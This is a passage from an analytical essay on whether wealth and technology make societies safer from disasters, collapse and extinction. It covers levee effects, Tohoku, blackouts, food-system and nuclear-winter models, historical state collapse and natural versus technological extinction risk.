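The gains before 1980 look even larger, but they depend on a few catastrophes. The average disaster killed 3,651 people in the 1960s and 79 in the 2010s, and Coronese and colleagues attribute most of the fall in deaths to the disappearance of huge outliers. One of these is a 1965 drought in India, which EM-DAT lists with 1.5 million deaths. Judging by how widely the 1960s figures vary, that entry probably accounts for almost nine-tenths of the decade's average. It may be far too high, because historians of famine count no great famine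 in India after independence.

Better record-keeping also exaggerates the fall, because the toll needed to rank in the top 1 per cent drops as more minor floods enter the database. Cael's results for Asia, which largely avoid this problem, suggest that at least part of the fall is real.

Coronese and colleagues also report a "worrying" divergence between rich and poor countries. They plotted deaths against people affected, both as a share of national population, decade by decade. Storms in rich countries came to kill and affect few people, while storms in poorer countries stayed deadly. For floods, only rich countries clearly improved. For all other types combined, mainly heat, drought, wildfires and landslides, the poorest countries improved sharply as the largest humanitarian crises disappeared, while rich countries got worse, probably because of heatwaves.

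But these plots show where most disasters lie and little about the extremes. In separate quantile regressions for each income group, the one-in-a-hundred toll in high-income countries fell by only 3 deaths a year, with a margin of error wide enough to include a rise. The biggest fall, over 200 deaths a year, was in lower-middle-income countries, and even that was hard to distinguish from chance. Rich countries had less room to improve because their tolls were much lower to begin with, but the evidence that they have become safer from their worst weather disasters is weak.

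By contrast, with national income held constant, property damage from a one-in-a-hundred disaster rose by about $26 million a year from 1960, ten times as fast as damage from the average disaster. Coronese, Lamperti and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence for sharp increase in the economic damages of extreme natural disasters*, also found extreme damages rising over time. In the paper's 2018 version, though, the rise is smaller and no longer distinguishable from zero if the analysis starts in 1980. Francesca Chiaromonte, one of the researchers, told PreventionWeb that the rise seemed sharper in temperate regions, perhaps because they had prepared less than the tropics.

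### The levee effect

Protection can make the largest disasters worse. If a flood ruins all 1,000 houses on a flood plain once every ten years on average, the expected loss is 100 houses a year. If the town then builds a levee that holds back everything except a flood that comes once in 200 years, the expected loss drops to 5 houses a year. But if developers build on the plain because it now looks safe, until it has 20,000 houses, the expected loss returns to 100 a year, and a flood that gets past the levee ruins 20,000 houses instead of 1,000.

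Geographers call this the levee effect. The idea goes back to the American geographer Gilbert White, who argued in the 1940s that people cause most flood losses by where they choose to build. The tradeoff is not necessarily bad, since each household in the example is 20 times safer than before and 19,000 more families have somewhere to live. But although people are less vulnerable in a typical year, the worst possible disaster is larger.

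New Orleans is the standard example. After Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of the city in 1965, the United States Army Corps of Engineers planned a larger system of levees. According to the planning scholar Raymond Burby, 79 per cent of the benefits the Corps claimed for the project were to come from new development on land the levees would make usable. Tens of thousands of new homes followed. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina broke through the defences, flooded about 80 per cent of the city and killed around a thousand people in Louisiana, compared with 58 there during Betsy. Bad engineering was also partly to blame, because several floodwalls collapsed before the water reached the height they were supposed to withstand.

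Ruknul Ferdous and colleagues (2020) compared four areas along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where embankments have protected some stretches much better than others since the 1960s. Population had grown densest where protection was best, and in the floods of 2017 the death rate was lower in the less protected areas. This fits the levee effect, but governments also tend to build embankments where people already live, and the comparison covers only four areas and one year of floods.

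### Tohoku, 2011

Japan was probably better prepared for tsunamis than any other country when a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off its north-eastern coast on 11 March 2011. The tsunami killed most of the roughly 18,500 people who died or went missing. Government seismologists had estimated a 99 per cent chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 in part of the same area within 30 years. A magnitude 9 earthquake releases nearly 180 times as much energy. Geologists had found sand that a tsunami in 869 had carried kilometres inland, but most of the coast's defences were still designed for the smaller waves of more recent centuries.

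The tsunami went over the town of Taro's wall, which was 10 metres high and more than two kilometres long. In Kamaishi, it wrecked one of the world's deepest breakwaters, which the government had finished only two years earlier, and about a thousand people in the city died. The operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had prepared for waves of about 6 metres, but the waves reached about 14. The water flooded the backup generators that should have kept the reactors cool, and three reactors melted down. Short had warned about this kind of joint failure.

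The defences still helped. Japanese engineers later calculated that Kamaishi's breakwater had cut the height of the waves reaching the city by about 40 per cent and delayed the flooding by six minutes, which gave people more time to reach high ground. In Taro, the 1896 tsunami killed about 83 per cent of residents, the 1933 tsunami about a third, and the 2011 tsunami about 4 per cent, even though its waves were at least as high as those of 1896. Warnings, drills and paved escape routes probably explain much of that improvement.

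Roshanak Nateghi and colleagues (2016) looked for the levee effect on this coast, using data on the tsunamis of 1896, 1933, 1960 and 2011. Places behind seawalls more than 5 metres high generally had lower death rates and less damage to houses. Lower walls appeared to have encouraged building in dangerous places and made the damage worse. So seawalls can save lives even when the largest waves overtop them, provided the walls are high enough.

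### Growing food without industry

Rich societies also depend more than poorer ones on electricity, fuel, fertiliser and imported goods, so a disaster that cut these off everywhere at once might hurt the most advanced countries most.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates what would happen to harvests if electricity grids failed worldwide. It suggests four possible causes: a severe solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks, a pandemic so deadly that workers stay away from power stations, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse wrecks electronics. The study covers wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which together provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat. The researchers fitted a statistical model relating current yields around the world to climate, soil, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery,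 then recalculated the yields without the industrial inputs.

In the first year, farmers can still run tractors on stored fuel, because the world keeps about 147 million tonnes of diesel above ground and agriculture uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Fertiliser and pesticide use falls to roughly a tenth of normal, and irrigation that needs powered pumps stops. After the first year the stocks are gone, and farmers have only manure and draft cattle.

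| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Industrialised farming regions lose the largest share of their yields. Yields fall by about 48 per cent in North America once stocks run out, and by up to 75 per cent in parts of central Europe. In Africa, where many farmers use little fertiliser and few machines, yields fall by an average of 26 per cent. But a larger percentage loss doesn't always leave less food. A field that normally produces 8 tonnes and loses half still produces more than one that normally produces 2 tonnes and loses a quarter.

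The true losses would probably be larger than these. Moersdorf and colleagues had no worldwide data on seeds, and most maize farmers buy hybrid seed each year from companies that would also have stopped working. Few farmers in rich countries know how to plough with oxen, and modern cattle are not bred for it. An earlier estimate, which assumed a return to pre-industrial yields, put the loss at about 60 per cent. The model also predicts, oddly, that rice would yield over 10 per cent more without pesticides. It overestimates yields in the poorest fields, which may partly explain why its predicted losses in Africa are so small.

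The world food system has been described as "robust, yet fragile". Trade lets it absorb a drought in one country more easily than isolated villages could, but a few large exporters supply much of the grain and fertiliser, so losing one could set off a chain of failures. This is a form of the levee effect, in which protection against ordinary floods can increase the damage from extreme ones.

### Food after a nuclear war

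A nuclear war could cut food production even in countries that were not bombed, because soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for years. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* describes a 2022 study in which Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues linked models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food each country would have. They assumed that countries would stop exporting food and that half of the grain now fed to livestock would go to people. The last column of the table is for the case where each country gives as many people as possible just enough food to survive.

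| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Fall in crop calories | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and its allies against Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | about 90% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

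These figures are based on 2010 populations, which totaled 6.7 billion for the countries in the study. In the largest war, about four in five of these people would have no food.

Wealth offers little protection here; latitude matters much more. Cooling shortens the growing season most in northern countries, many of which are rich. In one of the middle scenarios, a war between India and Pakistan cuts food production by 30 to 86 per cent in the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and North Korea, but by less than 10 per cent in India and Pakistan themselves, not counting damage from the bombs. Australia does comparatively well because its wheat still grows.

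The number of people without food depends almost as much on trade as on harvests. If the world shared its food equally after the smallest war, everyone would have enough. After the 47-million-tonne war, equal sharing could still feed everyone if people ate all the grain now fed to livestock and wasted no food. The estimate of 2.5 billion people without food therefore depends partly on the assumption that borders close. Sen's argument that people can starve without any great shortage of food applies here to whole countries.

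Xia told Scientific American that the study relies on many assumptions and simplifications. Some make the result too bleak, because farmers in the models don't switch to hardier crops and nobody turns to greenhouses or seaweed. Others make it too mild, because the study leaves out fallout, wrecked ports and the loss of fertiliser factories. The amount of soot is the most disputed assumption. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the smallest war in 2018 and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to wash it out. Critics replied that the simulated city contained too little fuel. Nobody has a way to settle this by experiment. The chance of such a war is a separate question that belongs with the other dangers technology creates.

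### When the power goes out

Models of total collapse are hard to check, but real power failures give some idea of how a rich society copes without electricity. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power almost completely. Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation, some 60 per cent of demand at that moment, within five seconds. Trains stopped, mobile networks failed and shops could not take cards. Engineers restarted the grid using hydroelectric stations and lines to France and Morocco, and nearly everyone had power again by the next morning. Early reports linked fewer than a dozen deaths to the blackout, several of them from the fumes of generators run at home.

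Early reports tend to miss deaths from blackouts, as they miss deaths from heat. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell (2012) found that deaths in New York City rose by about 28 per cent during the blackout of August 2003, or about 90 extra deaths. That is many more than the accidental deaths people noticed at the time, but a tiny share of the city's 8 million people.

Longer power failures are worse. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, some homes had no electricity for almost a year. The government first counted 64 deaths, but researchers at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February, or about one person in 1,100. The lack of power did not cause all of these deaths, because the storm had also damaged roads, water supplies and hospitals. But the deaths occurred even though Puerto Rico received generators, fuel, food and repair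 crews from the mainland, and many of its people could leave.

Texas came close to a longer blackout in February 2021. During a winter storm, its grid operator cut power to millions of homes to keep the system running, and the state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The operator said the grid had been less than five minutes from a total collapse, which could have taken weeks or months to repair.

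### Stocks, substitutes and repair

The wealth that makes countries dependent on complex systems also pays for spare parts, stores of food and people who know how to fix things. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture (2025)* considers a case in which all farming stops at once but factories, roads and power stations survive. The United States has far more stored food per person than most other large countries, which would give it time to produce more alternative foods. It also has a varied industrial base that might keep working without trade, whereas a poor country that lost its harvest would have neither the stores nor the industry.

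Past shocks to trade also turned out milder than many people had feared. In 2021 Germany got more than half of its imported gas from Russia. Russia stopped pipeline deliveries in 2022, and business leaders warned of mass unemployment. Germany used less gas, bought more from Norway and built terminals for liquefied gas within months, and its economy stagnated but did not collapse. But Europe outbid poorer buyers for liquefied gas, and Pakistan suffered power cuts. World food prices reached a record in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and fell below their pre-war level within a year.

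Cuba and North Korea faced a more severe shock in the early 1990s, when the Soviet Union collapsed and both lost most of their cheap oil and fertiliser. Average food intake in Cuba fell by about a third and adults lost around 5 kilograms, but Cuba avoided famine, while hundreds of thousands of people died in a famine in North Korea. Cuba's longer growing season helped, but its government also rationed food fairly evenly and let farmers sell part of their crops. Neither country was rich, and organisation seems to have mattered more than income, as it did in Bangladesh.

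Market incentives may also reduce the losses from a fertiliser shortage. Moersdorf and colleagues suggest that farming with fewer industrial inputs would make the food system more resilient, though they acknowledge that organic farming needs more land. One expert quoted in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* rejected the organic solution and argued that farm households respond to economic incentives. When fertiliser becomes scarce, its price rises, and farmers have a reason to use it where it does the most good. The model instead cuts fertiliser by the same percentage on every field, so it may overstate the losses in the first year, though this matters less once farmers cannot buy fertiliser at any price.

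In nearly all the cases where rich societies absorbed the shock, something outside the damaged area still worked. France had electricity when Spain did not, and Norway had gas when Russia cut off Germany. A worldwide failure would remove that outside help. Global food reserves would last only four to seven months, according to Moersdorf and colleagues. Large power transformers, which solar storms and electromagnetic pulses can destroy, take 12 to 24 months to make even now, and the factories that make them need electricity.

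## Did past societies become harder to destroy as they grew?

No rich industrial society has ever collapsed completely, so there is no modern example of how one would end. Many older societies did collapse, including some of the largest and most advanced of their time. If growth makes societies harder to destroy, the effect should show up over thousands of years.

"Collapse" can mean different things. In *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025), Luke Kemp, who studies global catastrophic risk at the University of Cambridge, uses "state collapse" to mean that a government falls apart and "population collapse" to mean that a large number of people die. He reserves "societal collapse" for cases where government, economy and population all break down together, quickly and for a long time.

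The vulnerability and toll claims are about deaths, so the end of a state is only indirect evidence about them. Mass death and the end of a state can each happen without the other. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, but the kingdoms of Europe survived it. In China, a general could overthrow a dynasty while most farmers went on paying much the same taxes to a new emperor.

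### Tainter: the rising cost of solving problems

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter proposed one of the best-known theories of collapse. In *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies* (Tainter, 1988), he argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. When harvests fail or neighbours attack, they add canals, officials or a standing army. Each addition takes resources every year, and because people try the most efficient solutions first, later ones take more resources and achieve less.

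Suppose a kingdom needs more food. It sends 1,000 workers to irrigate the valley floor, and they grow enough for 10,000 people. When that land runs out, another 1,000 workers dig canals on the slopes and grow enough for 3,000. A further 1,000 build terraces on the mountainside and grow enough for 800. Total output rises at every step, but each group of workers adds less than the one before, and the terrace workers grow less than they eat. Economists call this shrinking gain from each extra unit of effort a declining marginal return. Tainter thought that bureaucracies, armies, education and research follow the same pattern.

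Tainter gives two reasons why declining returns make a society fragile. First, it spends its surplus on running costs and has nothing left for emergencies. Rome survived huge defeats by Hannibal in the third century BC, when conquest was still profitable, but a defeat at Adrianople in AD 378, smaller relative to the empire's size and wealth, weakened it badly. Second, people gain less from belonging. As taxes rise and roads crumble, provinces break away and peasants stop caring who rules them. Tainter sees collapse as a way of cutting costs, and he notes that the Germanic kingdoms that replaced Rome in the west dealt with later invasions at lower cost.

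If he is right, growth makes a society more robust at first and more fragile later, the reverse of a Kuznets curve. But he thinks a society can escape this for a time by conquering its neighbours or finding a new source of energy. He also thinks strong rivals prevent collapse, because they take over any territory that a failing state loses. The Byzantine Empire shrank in this way for centuries without a sudden loss of complexity.

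These exceptions make the theory hard to test. If a society with declining returns survives, the theory's supporters can point to the society's rivals or energy supply, and if it collapses, they can infer that its returns must have been declining. Nobody can check this by adding up the benefits of the Roman state in AD 200 and AD 400. Hartley (2022) found in *State Crisis Theory* that many theories of crisis rely on diminishing returns but disagree about which returns diminish and why.

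The Roman case is also weaker than it looked in 1988. Archaeologists surveying the countryside have found that farming thrived in several western provinces in the fourth century, which is hard to reconcile with a peasantry ruined by taxes. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins gives more weight to invasion and bad luck.

### Do states weaken with age?

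Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, tested whether states become more likely to end as they get older. They used 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800 in the Mortality of States (MOROS) database, and 291 states in Seshat, a large historical database that archaeologists and historians maintain.

They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. It estimates a hazard rate for each age, such as the share of states reaching their hundredth year that ended soon afterwards. A constant rate, which an earlier study of 42 empires had found, would mean that age makes no difference. A falling rate would support Nassim Taleb's idea, described in *Theories and Models*, that the longer a civilisation has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue.

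Scheffer and colleagues found that the rate rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern appeared in both databases. It also remained when they left out dynasties, which often end in family disputes, according to *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), a BBC article by members of the team.

States missing from the records could account for some of this rise. A kingdom that lasted eight years is less likely to appear in an encyclopedia of empires than one that lasted eighty, so young states may look safer than they were. The levelling off is also ambiguous. If some states are sturdier than others, the weak ones end first and the survivors are a sturdier group, so the average risk can level off even if each state grows weaker with age.

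The databases also count very different events as the end of a state. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that Rome's change from republic to empire and a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another both count. MOROS leaves out city-states, and Kemp excluded 30 other societies, including the Maya and the Indus Valley civilisation, because their dates were too uncertain or they might not have been states. Even famous dates are open to dispute. The usual end date for the Byzantine Empire is 1453, but one could argue for 1204, when crusaders captured its capital.

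Larger states did not last longer, according to Kemp's *Goliath's Curse*. It puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, and that of empires covering more than a million square kilometres at 155. If the risk of ending were the same every year, it would be about 0.3 per cent a year for states in general and 0.65 per cent for the large empires. But any empire that large is recorded even if it lasts only a decade, while a small state may need to last for centuries before anyone writes about it, which would exaggerate the difference.

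In *All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2024) from the Seshat project compared 168 historical crises and recorded consequences such as civil war, population loss and political reform. The outcomes varied widely and were largely unpredictable from a society's territory, the size of its administration or how recently it existed. This counts against the idea that bigger or later societies came through crises either better or worse.

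### Kemp: inequality

Scheffer and colleagues do not know why states become more vulnerable. They suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that extract wealth for a few as possible causes, but did not test any of them. Kemp, a member of the team, puts most of the blame on inequality. He calls societies built on domination "Goliaths", after the biblical giant who was imposing but easy to kill.

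In Kemp's account, the rich take a growing share of what a society produces and fight one another over it. Everyone else becomes poorer, less healthy and less willing to defend the system, until a drought, epidemic or invasion brings it down. Tainter weighs the benefits of complexity against its burdens for a society as a whole, whereas Kemp looks at how they are divided among its members. *The People's History of Collapse*, a summary of the book, adds that democratic participation makes societies more resilient, which fits Sen's argument about famine.

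The evidence that inequality was the cause is weak. The BBC article mentions a calculation that the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the way to the greatest possible wealth inequality. But Branko Milanovic, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, in *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (2011), estimated a similar figure for income in the Roman Empire in AD 14, more than four centuries before the west fell. Inequality may have weakened Rome slowly, but a condition that lasted that long cannot explain why the west fell when it did, or why the eastern half survived.

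### Did frequent shocks make people tougher?

Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, studied populations directly, including many that never had a state. They gathered radiocarbon dates from 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, covering 30,000 years. People leave charcoal, bones and seeds wherever they live, so a century with many dated remains probably had more people than one with few. They fitted a curve of steady growth to each region and identified 154 downturns, periods when activity was well below the curve. The median downturn lasted 98 years.

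They measured how far activity fell (resistance) and how much of the loss a population had recovered by the end of the downturn (resilience). If *b* is activity at the start, *x* the lowest point and *e* the level at the end:

resistance = 1 − 2(*b* − *x*) / (*b* + (*b* − *x*))

resilience = 2(*b* − *x*) / ((*b* − *x*) + (*b* − *e*)) − 1

If activity falls from 100 to 60 and then recovers to 90, resistance is 0.43 and resilience is 0.6. Resistance is 1 if activity doesn't fall at all, and resilience is 1 if it recovers fully. The median resilience was 0.64, so a typical population had regained about 78 per cent of its losses when the downturn ended.

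Populations with more frequent downturns resisted them better and recovered better. The frequency of downturns accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent of the variation in resilience. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups, and were both more vulnerable and more resilient overall. Riris and colleagues suggest that survivors of a crisis learn about their land, strengthen ties with neighbouring groups and invest in things like storage and irrigation. This would be Wildavsky's learning by trial and error, happening over thousands of years.

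But the result depends on an odd measure of frequency. For each downturn, the researchers divided the number of downturns the region had experienced so far by the length of that downturn. A region's fourth downturn scores 100 per thousand years if it lasted 40 years and only 10 if it lasted 400. Short downturns give activity less time to fall, so high scores would go with small losses even if nobody had learned anything. The South African region with the highest typical score had only 17 downturns in 9,950 years, fewer than two per millennium.

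The sample also depends on survival, because a region can have a tenth downturn only if people lived through the first nine or resettled it afterwards. Radiocarbon dates do not show whether the settlers were descendants of those who left.

Other archaeological evidence points the opposite way. The BBC article describes research on the first farmers of Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, whose populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks just before they collapsed. People might learn from crises over thousands of years even as particular societies lose the ability to recover, but it is hard to know from such coarse data.

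Dating is a problem for nearly all work of this kind. If each date is uncertain by a century, a drought and a collapse can seem to coincide when one happened long after the other. Plunkett and Swindles (2022), in *Bucking the trend*, reduced this problem at a remote upland site in the north of Ireland by using layers of volcanic ash from eruptions of known date. They found that people kept using this marginal land through the climate swings of the last thousand years.

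### What collapse meant for ordinary people

Most written accounts of collapse come from people who had a lot to lose. After Egypt's Old Kingdom broke up around 2181 BC, a provincial governor named Ankhtifi claimed in his tomb inscription that all of Upper Egypt was dying of hunger and that people were eating their children. Kemp argues that archaeologists have found little sign of mass death, and that the tombs of commoners became richer and more numerous. Ankhtifi also had reason to exaggerate, because he was presenting himself as the region's saviour.

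The evidence on living standards after the fall of Rome in the west is mixed. Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten (2005) collected the heights of thousands of European skeletons and found that people became taller in the fifth and sixth centuries, which suggests better diets. Ward-Perkins points out that good pottery, tiled roofs and small coins disappeared from ordinary homes in much of the west, and that cattle became smaller. Both may be true. Wars and epidemics left more land for each survivor, so people could eat better while owning less, and average height does not measure how many had died.

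Experiences also varied by place. Kemp imagines a woman born in Roman Britain in AD 360, who would have seen its towns, coinage and army disappear by the time she was sixty. A landowner in southern France over the same years might have noticed little change except in who collected his taxes.

Archaeologists often cannot tell whether the people a city lost died or moved away. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, and Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids near the Mississippi, lost half its population within fifty years in the twelfth century. Families who returned to farming left few remains. Tainter notes that some of the Maya's lost population may also have migrated.

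Skeletons from one Greek city suggest that people did not live longer under empire or after it ended. According to *Urban survival, population dynamics and historical transitions in Thessaloniki (316 BC-AD 1500)*, the remaining life expectancy of a twenty-year-old there was about 24 years before Roman rule, 22 under Rome, 20 to 21 under the Byzantines and less than 13 afterwards. The samples are from a single city, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

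Kemp's main modern example is Somalia, whose government collapsed in 1991. A decade later, infant mortality was 24 per cent lower than under the dictator Siad Barre, deaths in childbirth were 30 per cent lower, and most measures of welfare had improved more than in neighbouring countries. School enrolment and literacy had fallen. The survivors may have been better off, but this comparison leaves out the famine of 1992, which killed more than 200,000 people amid the fighting that followed the collapse.

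The worst case on record is the Americas after 1492. The Aztec and Inca empires ruled millions of people, and Spain conquered both within about fifty years. Alexander Koch and colleagues (2019) estimate that around 90 per cent of the people of the Americas, some 55 million, had died by 1600, mostly from diseases new to them. Losing their governments made things worse, but the diseases also devastated peoples who had never had a state.

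### What carries over to the modern world

The finding that states weaken over two centuries should not be used to predict when a modern state will end, because many of the endings in the data were changes of ruler that an election can now bring about. Modern evidence also suggests that new states are more fragile than old ones. Fearon and Laitin found civil war especially likely in a country's first two years of independence, and *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* cites Francis Fukuyama's view that long-established states, such as Japan and Germany after 1945, are better at reform and rebuilding. Scheffer partly disagrees. According to the University of Exeter, he thinks unfairness and scarcity can still cause violence, as they did in the past.

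Most people in past societies could survive without their state because they grew their own food. Even at the height of the Roman Empire, about nine people in ten were farmers. Today more than half of humanity lives in cities, and most city dwellers depend on power and trade. Kemp estimates that the average European now uses about 230,000 calories a day, in food, fuel and everything else, compared with 4,000 for a hunter-gatherer in the last ice age. Tainter would see this extra energy as the main reason modern societies haven't collapsed. In *Sustainability of Complex Societies* (Tainter, 1995), he argued that modern societies also face diminishing returns and will need more energy to keep solving their problems.

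Tainter's point about rivals implies that a lasting collapse today would require many states to fail at once, because states cover almost all the land on Earth and others can usually step in when one fails. Somalia is a partial exception, because no neighbour took it over when its state failed. But relief, trade and money from Somalis abroad still came from functioning countries.

If the work on frequent downturns holds up, it applies to hazards that recur, such as droughts, floods and epidemics. It gives little reassurance about dangers that societies have not met before. Riris and colleagues mention a case much like the levee effect, in which Norse settlers in Greenland protected themselves against crop failure by eating mostly seafood, but then became more vulnerable when the North Atlantic cooled over a longer period.

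These collapses were all regional and people elsewhere carried on, so they don't measure the existential claim. The closest evidence on extinction comes from other human species, all of which had died out by about 30,000 years ago. Kemp cites a survey of 216 specialists who mostly attributed the Neanderthals' extinction to their small, scattered populations, with climate and competition from modern humans as added pressures. By one calculation, a 1.5 per cent drop in the number of children reaching adulthood could have wiped out the Neanderthals within 2,000 years.

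In the late ice age, only about half a million modern humans lived in Africa, Asia, Europe and Australia combined. Growing to 8 billion has almost certainly made humanity much harder to wipe out through cold, hunger or the slow decline that ended the Neanderthals.

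## Does technology create dangers faster than wealth removes them?

If natural causes such as cold, hunger and volcanoes were never likely to wipe out humanity, growing richer removed little extinction risk, and even a small danger from technology could outweigh the whole gain.

### How dangerous is nature?

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how high the natural risk of extinction could be, mainly from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. They did not list individual dangers such as asteroids, volcanoes and plagues, because any such list might miss one nobody has thought of.

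If natural causes have a constant yearly chance *μ* of ending the species, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 500 million. Humanity has lasted that long, so a rate this high is very hard to believe. The table shows how high the rate could be before survival becomes unlikely.

| Record of survival | Years | Yearly rate that gives a 1 in 10 chance of lasting so long | Yearly rate that gives a 1 in a million chance |
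|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, from older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The whole genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower. The bottom row needs some caution, because the genus survived while several of its species died out. But the fossils of those species suggest a similar figure. The typical human relative lasted about 620,000 years, which fits a rate of roughly 1 in 900,000 a year.

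An obvious problem with the inference is that only survivors can make it. If early humans had died out, nobody would be here to count the years, so perhaps any scientist would find a long record of survival, however dangerous the world was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the effect of survivor bias with four models of how long a species takes to develop science. In the simplest, science arrives at a random time. Suppose it takes a million years on average, but extinction usually comes within a thousand. The few lineages that developed science before dying out would have done so quickly, so their scientists would typically find a record of about a thousand years, whereas human scientists find one of 200,000. In this model, survivor bias raises the strictest limit by only about a fifth and the looser one by less than double.

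The bias is severe only if science could hardly have arisen much earlier than it did. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia. I give this evidence less weight, because people can make art long before they are able to date fossils. Farming also began separately in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so the climate may have determined when it started.

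Evidence that has little to do with whether humans developed science is more reassuring. The highest estimate Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for a typical mammal species is a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction a year. Asteroids more than 5 kilometres wide hit the Earth about once in 6 million years. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, which would exceed the limit if each threatened extinction. But people in South Africa thrived through the worst eruption of the past 2 million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

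At 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of natural extinction in a century is about 1 in 8,700, so growth could have removed at most that much risk. This limit applies only to extinction, and only to dangers that have not grown. The danger from natural viruses may have grown, because modern travel could spread them to places they would once never have reached.

### Nuclear weapons

Harmless events have set off false alarms of nuclear attack several times. In 1979 a training tape caused American warning screens to show a mass Soviet launch. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. In 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin.

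The closest the world has come to nuclear war was probably the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues combined the lower figure with an assumption that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. This gives a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction in that year, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes.

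The comparison is less striking than it looks because it uses the worst year. If 1962 had been the only year of nuclear danger since 1945, the average risk over those 81 years would be about 1 in 240,000 a year. That is still several times the limit of 1 in 870,000, but far below 1 in 14,000.

In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the cryptographer Martin Hellman estimated the yearly chance of a full nuclear war by multiplying four numbers:

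- 6 per cent a year for an event that could set off a crisis like Cuba's
- a one in three chance that it does
- a 10 to 50 per cent chance that somebody then uses a nuclear weapon
- a 10 to 50 per cent chance that this leads to all-out war

One estimate puts the risk of nuclear war at between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year, or between 2 and 39 per cent over a century. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) used a model of false alarms to estimate the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at around 1 per cent a year, with a very wide range. Both estimates depend on guesses about the last steps to war, which have never happened. A false alarm is evidence that warning systems fail, but also that something else stopped the failure from leading to war.

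Even a full nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that to do so a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in every kind of environment and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. The worst modelled war would leave most people, but not all, without food. A lasting collapse of civilisation is easier to imagine and would also be an existential catastrophe, but nobody has a good way to estimate how likely survivors would be to rebuild.

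### Engineered pathogens and laboratory accidents

Laboratories have released dangerous microbes by accident. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had vanished two decades earlier reappeared and spread around the world. It so closely resembled viruses from the 1950s that most researchers suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. In 1978, after smallpox had disappeared from nature, it killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

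The plant belonged to a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, although the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. Evolution does not favour viruses that kill as many people as possible, but a weapons designer might. The long record of human survival therefore sets no upper limit on this danger.

The same advances in biology also protect people. Cheap genetic sequencing, for example, can identify a new virus within days, which helped researchers develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly. Whether biology has raised or lowered the chance of a civilisation-ending epidemic depends on whether defenders can stay ahead of attackers, and there is no long record of that either.

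### Putting numbers on the danger

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave his own estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range predictions, to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The table gives the median answer of each group.

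| Source of danger | Ord, 2020 | Specialists, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
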